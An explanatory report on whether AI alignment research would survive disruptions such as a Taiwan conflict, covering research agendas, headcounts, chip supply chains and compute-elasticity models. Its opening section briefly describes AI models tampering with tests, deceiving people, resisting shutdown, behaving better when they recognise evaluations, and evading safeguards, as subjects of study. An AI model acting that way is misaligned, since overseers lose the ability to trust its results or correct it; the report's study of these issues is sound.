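# Would alignment research survive a major geopolitical disruption?

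## What is alignment research, and what does it need to keep going?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and society intend, and on checking whether they do. It is needed because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They take a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, train it on text and other data, reward some of its answers and not others, and then have to find out by experiment what it will do. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass a test may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the test.

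*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines alignment as shaping AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The wider term "AI safety" also covers deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help with cyberattacks, and most counts of staff and papers use this wider sense. Capability research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer, is a much larger field, though the same companies do a great deal of both.

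Alignment research depends on chips, access to other people's models, and colleagues in several countries. A war or a government order can cut off any of these.

### The main research agendas

Alignment research consists of research agendas, each with its own question and method.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model while it works. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey built from some 800 links, describes an ambitious version in which researchers break a model into interacting components, state what each one computes, and test those claims by checking each component's causal effects. The web edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), describes a more modest version called pragmatic interpretability, which relies on lightweight tools such as probes. A probe reads a single property, such as whether the model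 is lying, from the model's internal activity.

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it and test remedies. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study disease in mice and flies. One active line of this work concerns a surprising effect. As Arb Research summarise it, training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave generally, even deceiving people and resisting shutdown.

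AI companies routinely train their models to behave well. They reward answers that people approve of, filter harmful material out of the training data, or write down a set of values and train the models to follow them.

Scalable oversight is about supervising work that is too difficult for a human to check directly. In debate, for example, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Researchers in a related agenda, AI control, assume that the model is actively trying to get around its safeguards and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway.

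Evaluation means testing what models can do and what they tend to do, especially frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. The tests listed in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* cover long tasks done without help, knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and a model's awareness of itself and its situation. That awareness makes evaluation harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

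Theory covers the mathematics of goals, learning and decision-making, and its most abstract branch is called agent foundations. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. In automated alignment research, AI models do much of the work in all these agendas under human supervision. Casper and colleagues report that AI developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work.

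Safety research has shifted towards attacking, defending and constraining models. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorted safety papers by topic, found that such work rose from 18% of papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, and agent foundations from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 figures are fragile, since the last two are what a sample of 34 papers would give (19 and 6 of them), and the paper warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50. A topic's share can also fall while its number of papers rises, because the field is growing. Still, the direction is clear enough, and it matters for survival because theorists need little that a government can withhold, while the growth has been in work on large chat models, which the researchers usually don't own.

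### Who does the work, and where

The largest teams are inside the companies that build frontier models. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic alone, working on topics from interpretability to model welfare, and others at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments also run institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore have counterparts. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and METR, which evaluates frontier models. University groups, including those at Berkeley, Oxford and Tsinghua in Beijing, work on nearly every alignment topic.

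Estimates of how many people do this work depend heavily on who is counting. The latest covers only companies, and comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, Olson roughly estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%, including some 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count does not define a safety role, so it may include people who moderate content or write policy, and the number doing alignment research is probably well below 373. Arb Research separately put the safety share below 5% at each of five large companies.

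The only tally of the whole field is rougher and dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched the web for organisations, visited their sites and estimated the technical staff of each, arriving at 68 active organisations and about 620 full-time posts. The tally also showed the field growing by 21% a year, which would bring the figure to around 750 by autumn 2026 if that rate has held. But it included only 15 people at OpenAI, where Olson counted 200, and it missed many Chinese groups. Counting more loosely, Arb Research estimate that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on training models for good behaviour. At most AI companies this is the job of the post-training teams, which adjust a model after its main training. The field probably numbers between the high hundreds and the low thousands.

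A field of that size with few large employers is easy to disrupt. All four companies in Olson's count are American or have an American owner, so the US government has some power over all 373 of those jobs.

### Five inputs

Every agenda draws on the same five inputs, though in very different amounts.

Compute is the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. Researchers who don't train models still need chips to run the ones they study, and an experiment that compares dozens of deliberately flawed models needs far more chips.

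Researchers have different levels of access to models. Any customer can send a model questions over the internet and read the answers, which is enough for many evaluations. Most interpretability work requires the model's parameters, which outsiders can usually get only for open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can download and run these models. Casper and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Company staff can also study a model before its release.

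Alignment research relies heavily on open publication, which lets a group in one country test or reuse a method from another within days, without asking permission. Arb Research was able to map most of the field's agendas using only public papers, forum posts and a year of tweets, though it concedes that relying on public information makes the map inaccurate by an unknown amount.

The fourth input is people and their ties across borders. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for the whole field, since few organisations outside a handful of companies and academic groups can do difficult alignment work quickly. MATS, one of the main training programmes, has supported only several hundred scholars since 2021. The paper uses the bottleneck claim as the opening premise for its proposal to recruit from IT consultancies and doesn't try to measure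 it, though the claim fits the headcounts. If talent is the bottleneck, losing fifty experienced people could hurt the field more than losing many chips.

Ties between alignment researchers cross the divide that matters most, between the United States and China. The Singapore meeting of May 2026 that led to the consensus document drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The document's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Lab. They signed as individuals, and agreeing on a list of priorities takes much less cooperation than running a laboratory together. But researchers who have met can at least write to each other when something goes wrong.

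The final requirement is money. Companies pay for their own teams. For work outside companies, the funding entries in Arb Research's survey repeatedly list the same grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for the survey.

One input can seldom replace another. Money does not restore access to a model that a government has withdrawn, and chips are little use to a team whose members have lost their visas.

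### Four disruptions

The first danger is the loss of Taiwanese chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI processors, and a war or blockade could stop deliveries for months or years. Chips already installed elsewhere would keep running, so computing capacity would at first grow more slowly rather than shrink.

A government is more likely to control AI companies through soft nationalization than by buying or seizing them. Under soft nationalization, officials steer a company through contracts, licences, orders and rules about access while its owners keep their shares. Officials can then decide which customers may use a model and which projects get the company's compute. This does not require a war. In June 2026, a US order took two leading models offline.

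Sanctions forbid dealings with particular countries, organisations or people. They usually cover goods and payments, but they can also cover knowledge. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export", so a conversation between two colleagues in the same California office can need a licence.

In wartime, governments classify results, which stops researchers from publishing them. Secret projects also compartmentalize information, giving each person only what their task requires. Researchers may keep working at full speed, but people outside these projects can no longer see what they find.

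These disruptions can arrive together, most obviously in a war over Taiwan. The fighting would stop the supply of chips, which would give Washington a reason to direct the remaining compute towards defence. Washington would also have reason to cut off Chinese institutes and classify whatever looked useful to an enemy. This is correlated risk, in which one event causes several things that a plan relies on to fail together. Suppose a research group in London plans to switch to the newest Chinese open-weight model if it loses access to an American one. The plan is sound if the American company merely changes its terms of service, but much weaker in a war, when Beijing may stop Chinese companies from releasing new models in the same month that the group loses the American one. The group could still run the copies it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated.

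### Three tests of survival

Very little has been written on whether alignment research would survive a major geopolitical disruption. The question falls outside the scope of the two broadest overviews of the field, since Arb Research excludes policy and strategy, and Casper and colleagues exclude AI policy research. Any answer has to draw on related evidence, such as estimates of chip supply, the June 2026 order, the record of wartime science and the effects of sanctions on other disciplines. None of this evidence fits perfectly. For example, physicists in the Second World War did not depend on a few private companies for the object they were studying.

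A research agenda can keep its staff and budget through a disruption and still stop mattering. So it helps to ask three questions about whether it has survived: does the work continue, do its results reach the people who build the strongest models, and does it keep pace with capability research?

Suppose a university team builds lie detectors for AI. It owns a few dozen chips and has downloaded an open-weight model, and its probes detect false statements in that model quite well. Then a government places the leading AI companies under secrecy rules. The team still has everything it needs from day to day and keeps publishing, so it passes the first test. But the companies' new models work differently inside, and the probes fail on them. Company staff who read the team's papers discover this within a week but aren't allowed to tell the team. The team never finds out, and it fails the second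 test because it spends the next two years perfecting a detector for a model that nobody at the frontier still uses.

The third test is about the speed of alignment research relative to capability research. If a chip shortage cut alignment research to half its former pace and capability research to a quarter, alignment research would gain ground despite slowing down. If the numbers were reversed, it would fall further behind, even if every laboratory stayed open. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an informal assessment from March, holds that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Casper and colleagues likewise find that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. On that evidence, alignment research may already be failing the third test in peacetime, in which case a disruption would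 widen or narrow an existing gap.

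## How much computing power would a Taiwan conflict remove?

The loss of computing power from a war over Taiwan would build up over months, because installed chips would keep running. The size of the loss depends on how much chip manufacturing happens in Taiwan, how long that manufacturing stops, and how fast the stock of chips would otherwise have grown.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory called a fab builds billions of transistors on it, layer by layer, and the wafer is then cut into separate processors. Advanced packaging then joins the processors to stacks of memory chips, so closely that data can move between them fast enough to keep the processors busy. Other companies mount the finished packages on boards and build the boards into servers.

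Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculating, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them.

TSMC has an even larger share of advanced packaging. Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post that quotes New York Times reporting at length, includes an analyst's estimate that TSMC does about 95% of it. According to the same reporting, each of Nvidia's new Rubin processors contains two large AI chips and eight stacks of 12 memory chips, or 96 memory chips in total. Two of the three main memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American but has large plants in Taiwan.

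| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced processors | About 90% of the world's supply | Samsung, behind TSMC in technology | One TSMC fab running in Arizona; Intel, also behind |
| Making memory | Some Micron plants | SK Hynix and Samsung | Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Nearly all of TSMC's 95% share | Small share | Small share; TSMC and Amkor plants planned in Arizona |
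| Building servers | Many of the main suppliers | Minor role | Some final assembly |

The last row is easy to overlook. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and AMD's rival system depends on Taiwanese packagers and server builders. A company that managed to obtain packaged processors during a war could still be short of the boards and racks to put them in.

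Taiwan in turn depends on other countries. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces the inputs to a TSMC fab. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan supplies speciality chemicals, and much of the design software is American. This matters for recovery because the tools needed to rebuild elsewhere come mostly from outside Taiwan.

### What Arizona can replace

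TSMC's site in Arizona is the main attempt to reduce this dependence. President Trump attended the ground-breaking for its fifth phase on 4 December 2026, and TSMC has now pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026). Most of that money has yet to produce any chips. As of July, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), the first fab was increasing its output, the second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and the third was due to receive its equipment in September 2027.

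TSMC's first fab in Arizona can process about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers at its plants in Taiwan. Industry analyst Handel Jones gave these figures to the New York Times, and the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported them in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), its summary of the newspaper's December article. Jones estimates that Arizona provides 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply. The Arizona fab's technology is also about two generations old, partly because Taiwanese rules require overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind.

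In a war, even that tenth would yield few finished AI chips at first, because TSMC still sends the Arizona output to Taiwan for packaging. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle, 2026), a New York Times investigation from February, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Phoenix to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States but did not mention that it was unfinished and had to go to Taiwan. In July, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Arizona still had to go there to be finished, and SETN's summary describes the same arrangement in December.

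Several projects aim to close the gap. Pollard and Brown (2026) reported in May, in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, that TSMC had announced the start of construction on a packaging plant in Arizona. TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging services there from the American company Amkor (TrendForce, *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact*, 2026). In October DIGITIMES (2026) reported a $2 billion deal under which another American company, GlobalFoundries, will make interposers, the layers that connect the chips inside a package. Once these plants work, the Arizona fabs will provide much better protection against a war over Taiwan. Until then, the fabs would keep making processors during a war, but nobody nearby could package them in volume. Switching to another company's packaging method would mean redesigning the package, and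 the interposer alone can take months to design.

### The Iran war as a partial test

The chip industry had a geopolitical shock in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The research group Epoch AI examined the consequences in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) on 10 April, two days after a ceasefire was announced.

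The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, and any gas it imports has to arrive by ship. TSMC uses about 8% of the island's electricity, but its power bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI calculated that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, and expected Taiwan to cut off other industrial customers first in a shortage.

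A helium shortage was a more serious risk. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and to keep unwanted gases away from them, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Gulf, mainly Qatar. South Korea said it had enough to last through June. An Epoch AI writer, who admitted knowing little about the helium market, expected chipmakers to outbid other users. Supply was still severely restricted in May, when the Stimson Center noted that Qatar had halted production.

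Iranian drones and missiles also directly hit Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf, disrupting some of Amazon's services, though none of the sites was built for AI. The Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a giant data centre under construction for OpenAI. Chips already installed are therefore safe only if they are out of range. Most AI data centres are in the United States, so the computing power at risk was a small part of the world's total, and Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10%.

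It concluded overall that the war would not be "a huge deal for the AI sector", even if Hormuz stayed closed for many more months, unless the fighting escalated dramatically. The forecast has held up so far. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that sales of AI computing power were still doubling about every nine months, based on data through mid-year.

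Taiwan's government draws a similar conclusion about its own supply chain. In July Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. The economics ministry dismissed the concern and called the supply chain resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reassuring TSMC's customers, but the Iran war provides some evidence for its claim. A large gas-producing country, which the government did not name, had also assured it of supplies. Taiwan's chip industry has more than 300 companies covering every stage from design to testing, which should help it work around a problem at any one of them.

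However, the Iran war mainly tested what happens when inputs become expensive. TSMC is so profitable that it can pay almost any price for gas or helium, but in a blockade tankers cannot get through at any price.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could put pressure on Taiwan in several ways, with very different effects on chips.

A customs quarantine is the mildest scenario. China's coast guard would order ships bound for Taiwan to submit to inspection, on the ground that the island is Chinese territory, and turn back any that refused. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so exports might continue while fuel and chemicals arriving by sea ran late. Beijing could tighten or lift the rules from week to week. Chip deliveries would probably slip by weeks, though a quarantine lasting many months would drain Taiwan's fuel stocks and become hard to tell from a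 blockade.

In a blockade, China's navy and air force would stop all ships and aircraft, so Taiwan could not export chips or import gas. Taiwan stores only enough liquefied gas for days or weeks, so the government would soon have to choose between supplying fabs, hospitals and homes. But the factories would survive, so the interruption would last about as long as the blockade, plus some weeks or months to restart the machines and replace spoiled wafers.

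An invasion could destroy the fabs, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that Chinese missiles could also easily wreck them from a distance. Pham and Scholten argue that capturing the fabs intact would gain China little, because the most advanced lines cannot run without ASML's machines and the rest of a supply chain that China does not control. Whether the fabs were destroyed or captured, their chip production would stop for years.

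Other manufacturers would need much of that time to catch up. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. Stratechery adds that moving a chip to another manufacturer's process also takes years, so Nvidia could not simply send its designs to Samsung or Intel. Some of this work could happen in parallel, and governments would presumably waive permits and pay almost anything. But TSMC first bought land in Arizona in 2020 and was still increasing output at its first fab there in July 2026. Three years seems optimistic for replacing a large part of Taiwan's output, and five or more seems realistic for replacing all of it.

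Officials who warn of a conflict have tended to give dates rather than probabilities. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that the threat would materialise within six years. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence told four technology executives that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Mickle reports both warnings and notes that many defence planners doubt a move could happen so soon. In July 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth warned of a possible economic blockade in 2028, Focus Taiwan reported.

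None of this is a forecast, because a deadline for an army to be ready is weak evidence of whether its government will use it. A planner who needs a probability has to assume one and see how much depends on it. A constant risk of 2% a year would add up to about 10% over five years, and 5% a year to about 23%. Even the lower risk would justify some preparation if the damage were large enough.

### Stock and flow

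The damage to computing power depends on how fast new chips are being added relative to the stock already installed, and sales have been growing very fast. If the computing power sold has doubled every nine months for long enough, the installed total doubles at the same pace, so half of the world's AI computing power would be less than nine months old.

If the supply stopped completely, the world's stock of computing power would stay constant instead of doubling every nine months, as it would have without a war. After *t* months, the world would have 2^(−*t*/9) of the computing power it would otherwise have had, which is half after nine months and a quarter after 18.

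A more realistic estimate accounts for chips that fail and can't be replaced without deliveries, and for production that would survive outside Taiwan. For illustration, the table includes one case in which a tenth of installed chips fail each year, and another in which a tenth of normal deliveries continue and grow as they would have in peacetime. A tenth is roughly Arizona's present share of TSMC's supply, so the second case is possible only once somebody can package the chips in America.

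| Months after the cut-off | No new chips | No new chips, a tenth of the stock fails each year | A tenth of deliveries continue, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 46% | 55% |
| 18 | 25% | 21% | 33% |
| 36 | 6% | 5% | 16% |

*Computing power available, as a share of what the world would have had without the conflict.*

In the first 18 months, hardware failures matter little compared with the lost growth in computing power. Surviving production matters more the longer the cut-off lasts. After three years, the world would have two and a half times as much computing power if a tenth of the supply survived as it would if none did, which is the best argument for the Arizona packaging plants.

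A short blockade would do much less lasting harm. If it stopped deliveries for six months, the world would end the blockade with 63% of the computing power expected by then. If factories immediately returned to the output planned for that date, the shortfall would shrink from 37% to 15% a year later, because the missing six months of deliveries would be a small part of a much larger stock. If the blockade also delayed every planned expansion by six months, the world would stay at 63% of the expected level for as long as the old growth rate lasted. The actual shortfall would probably fall between these two cases.

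All these percentages are measured against continued rapid growth, which might not have happened even without a conflict. TSMC's main packaging lines already fall about 30% short of demand, and Wei does not expect its current investment to raise capacity significantly until 2028. If the stock would have doubled only every 12 months, an 18-month cut-off would leave 35% of the expected computing power rather than 25%. Even at 25%, the world would have roughly as much computing power as it has today, so researchers would not have to go back to the models of 2023.

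Stockpiles might delay the start of the decline. Mickle describes a confidential report, commissioned in 2022 by the US chip industry's trade association, which found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. AI companies in 2026 probably have fewer spare chips, since they use new processors as soon as they get them.

The loss would also fall unevenly between countries. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are already considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at TSMC or other foreign factories. If China's AI industry learns to manage without Taiwan, a cut-off would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. But the 2022 report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce China's economic output by 16% and US output by 11%,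 about twice the fall in the 2008 recession. Bloomberg Economics put the worldwide cost of a conflict at more than $10 trillion. A slump of that size would free some computing power by reducing demand for AI, but it would also shrink the fortunes of the donors who pay for alignment research outside companies.

### Who would get the remaining chips

A worldwide average doesn't show who would get computing power first, which is what matters most to a small research group. The largest buyers have already reserved capacity. Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* reports that Nvidia secured 60% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging capacity through 2026, and Nvidia sells mostly to companies that place very large orders. In a war, the US government would probably put defence and intelligence work first. The big cloud companies and the AI developers that have long contracts with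 them would come next, since the cloud companies own most of the installed chips. Universities and nonprofits, which often rent chips by the hour or depend on donated time, would be among the last.

The memory shortage of 2026 shows that a shortage of one component can leave others unused, even in an ordinary market. AI data centres have bought so much memory that too little is left for other products. TechSpot reported that TSMC was holding $1 billion worth of finished iPhone chips because even Apple's assemblers could not get enough memory to go with them. But Apple expected to meet initial demand for its new phones.

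Buyers of the cheapest products are doing much worse. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC also expects the number of phones sold for under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Supply agreements and fixed AI orders take about half of the available memory. Manufacturers short of parts use them in the products that earn the most, so the cheapest products disappear first.

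A cut-off in the supply of new chips could also make existing ones more expensive to rent. Epoch AI puts the rent of an H100, an older Nvidia chip that many researchers still use, at roughly $2 an hour. At that price, a group that runs 64 of them all year spends about $1.1 million. If the rent doubled, the same budget would pay for only 32, even if every existing chip still worked. Rents could easily more than double, because AI companies unable to buy new processors would bid for old ones.

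Groups that use only finished models would feel the shortage differently. When computing power runs short, AI companies limit how much each customer can use. Scientific American notes that these limits fall mostly on monthly subscriptions, where a heavy user can cost the company more than the fee. Companies have less reason to limit customers who pay by the amount of text processed, because those customers cover their own costs. A researcher running thousands of tests through a subscription would probably reach the limits early, while one with a pay-as-you-go account would get a larger bill.

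## Would a chip shortage slow alignment more than AI development?

A chip shortage would slow alignment research, but it would also delay the models that alignment methods have to be ready for. The third test of survival is whether alignment research keeps pace with capability research, and that depends on how much a loss of compute would slow each of them.

### Two exponents

In a simple model, each kind of research has a compute elasticity, an exponent that links its pace to its compute. The exponent is *e* for capability research and *a* for alignment research. If compute falls to a fraction *q* of what it would have been, capability research keeps *q*^*e* of its pace and alignment research keeps *q*^*a*. With an exponent of 0.5, a quarter of the compute gives half the pace. With an exponent of 1, it gives a quarter of the pace, and with an exponent of 0, the pace does not change.

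Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that *e* is 0.5. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked whether an AI company's customers or its capability researchers should give up compute when the company expands its safety research. In the reference case, capability research gets 50% of the company's compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Gan's "safety research" aims to prevent a loss of human control over misaligned AI, so it is close to alignment research.

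Gan treats safety research differently from capability research. Safety researchers gain half of what they learn without any compute of their own, by studying models the company already runs for customers. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. This formula depends only on the share, so a shortage that cut every use of compute by the same proportion would not slow safety research.

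In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to about 15% by taking compute from customers lowers it to 58%, and using most of the extra compute early lowers it to about 51%. These percentages follow from risk judgments Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. The best source of the extra compute depends partly on *e*. Below 0.31, a cut in compute delays capability research so little that capability research should always give up some of its share. Above 0.85, the delay is so harmful that all the extra compute should come from customers. Gan considers values in both ranges compatible with the evidence, so 0.5 is a middle value in a wide range.

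The 5% share is also an assumption, though a reasonable one. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan's reference case gives safety a larger share, 9% of research compute (5 points out of 55). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute understates the effort. This is also some reason to think that *a* is lower than *e*.

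### Can researchers replace chips?

The value of *e* depends on how well people can make up for missing compute. A researcher with fewer chips can choose experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers can find out which only by running the large ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is high if labour easily replaces compute and zero if the two are useless without each other. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

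They got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments the compute could run, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second result.

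Other writers have chosen a formula and worked out its implications. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress varies with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which unlimited AI labour on a fixed stock of chips could speed up progress by at most about 30 times. The same formulas can be applied to a chip shortage that cuts compute to a quarter and leaves labour unchanged.

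| Formula | Pace of capability research on a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|
| Gan | 50% |
| Greenblatt's model, used by Tadepalli | 54% |
| Forethought | About 48% |
| Whitfill and Wu, labour replaces compute easily | About 58% |
| Whitfill and Wu, labour cannot replace compute | 25% |

*The Forethought figure and the 58% figure give labour and compute equal weight.*

Four of the five results are close to half, but three of the formulas are modelling choices that may draw on the same intuitions, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The 25% in the last row may be too pessimistic for a shortage. If companies stop making their training runs larger, the same stock of chips can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The companies would lose the benefits of larger models but could keep improving their algorithms.

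However, all these calculations hold labour constant, and AI, which also runs on chips, now does some of the labour. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research labour as supplied by compute. If AI did all the work in Greenblatt's model, a shortage would reduce labour and experiments together, the two exponents would sum to 1, and a quarter of the compute would give a quarter of the pace. The same applies to automated alignment research. As AI models take over more of the work, both *e* and *a* should rise, so even if *a* is low today, it may not stay low.

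### A quarter of the compute

If a war cut off the supply of new chips, AI companies could have a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had after about 18 months. If *e* is 0.5, capability research would then run at half its expected pace.

There is no good measurement of *a* for alignment research, so the value of 0.2 used here is purely illustrative. If alignment keeps its 5% share of compute, it retains 0.25^0.2, or 76%, of its pace and gains ground on AI development. If its share also falls to 2%, it has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, but it retains 0.1^0.2, or 63%, of its pace and still gains ground. With *a* at 0.5, the same cut in share leaves it with 32% of its pace, and it falls behind.

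A variation on Gan's formula gives similar results to setting *a* to 0.2. It assumes that half of alignment research needs no compute and that the pace of the other half is proportional to the square root of the amount of compute it gets, rather than of its share. Alignment research would then keep 75% of its pace with a 5% share of compute and 66% with a 2% share.

The break-even share is the share of compute alignment would need for both kinds of research to slow equally. If *s* is alignment's new share in per cent, this happens when (*q* × *s*/5)^*a* = *q*^*e*, so *s* = 5 × *q*^(*e*/*a* − 1).

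| *a* | Alignment's pace with a 5% share | Alignment's pace with a 2% share | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 20% | 7.4% |

*Compute falls to a quarter of what it would have been, and capability research keeps 50% of its pace in every row.*

Alignment research can lose most of its share of compute and still advance relative to capability research if it depends on compute much less. If it depends on compute more, it needs a larger share than it had before the war to avoid falling behind.

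The results are also sensitive to *e*, and both results for a 2% share reverse within the range Gan considers plausible. At 0.31, capability research would keep 65% of its pace, and alignment research with an *a* of 0.2 and a 2% share would fall slightly behind instead of gaining. At 0.85, capability research would keep only 31%, and alignment research would gain very slightly even with an *a* of 0.5 and a 2% share.

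### Why alignment's share might fall

A company at war, or working for a government at war, has a reason to cut research that doesn't help it win. The cut would also be easy. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning managers can move chips from one kind of work to another without buying more.

But they would gain very little. In Gan's reference case, giving all of safety research's compute to capability research would speed up capability research by less than 5%. A company that needs its models to follow orders reliably on military networks would also want some alignment work, though probably the kind that fixes a specific fault within weeks. It could more easily cut longer-term research.

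Past pledges of compute offer alignment research little protection. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That amount was fixed, and OpenAI's compute has grown greatly since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the earlier figure is about 1.2% of the later one. The pledge may also have covered chips on order, which would make it somewhat larger. A fixed pledge quickly becomes a smaller share of the total when compute is growing fast, but in a shortage it would protect alignment research better than a pledge of a percentage.

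Gan also cites Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, who called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to monitoring their models' alignment but does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

Military demand could help or hurt alignment research, depending on which compute the government takes. If it takes chips from capability research to run existing models for intelligence analysis, frontier development slows further. If it wants stronger models and takes the chips from customers, capability research might expand from 50% to 70% of the remaining compute. Capability research would then run at 59% of its expected pace instead of 50%, close to the 63% for alignment research in the optimistic case with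 a 2% share.

Frontier companies might also lose less compute than the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could take over chips now used to recommend videos or run smaller companies' models. A developer that kept half of its expected compute would do capability research at 71% of the expected pace. An independent alignment group that was outbid and kept only a tenth would work at 63% of its expected pace, even with an *a* of 0.2.

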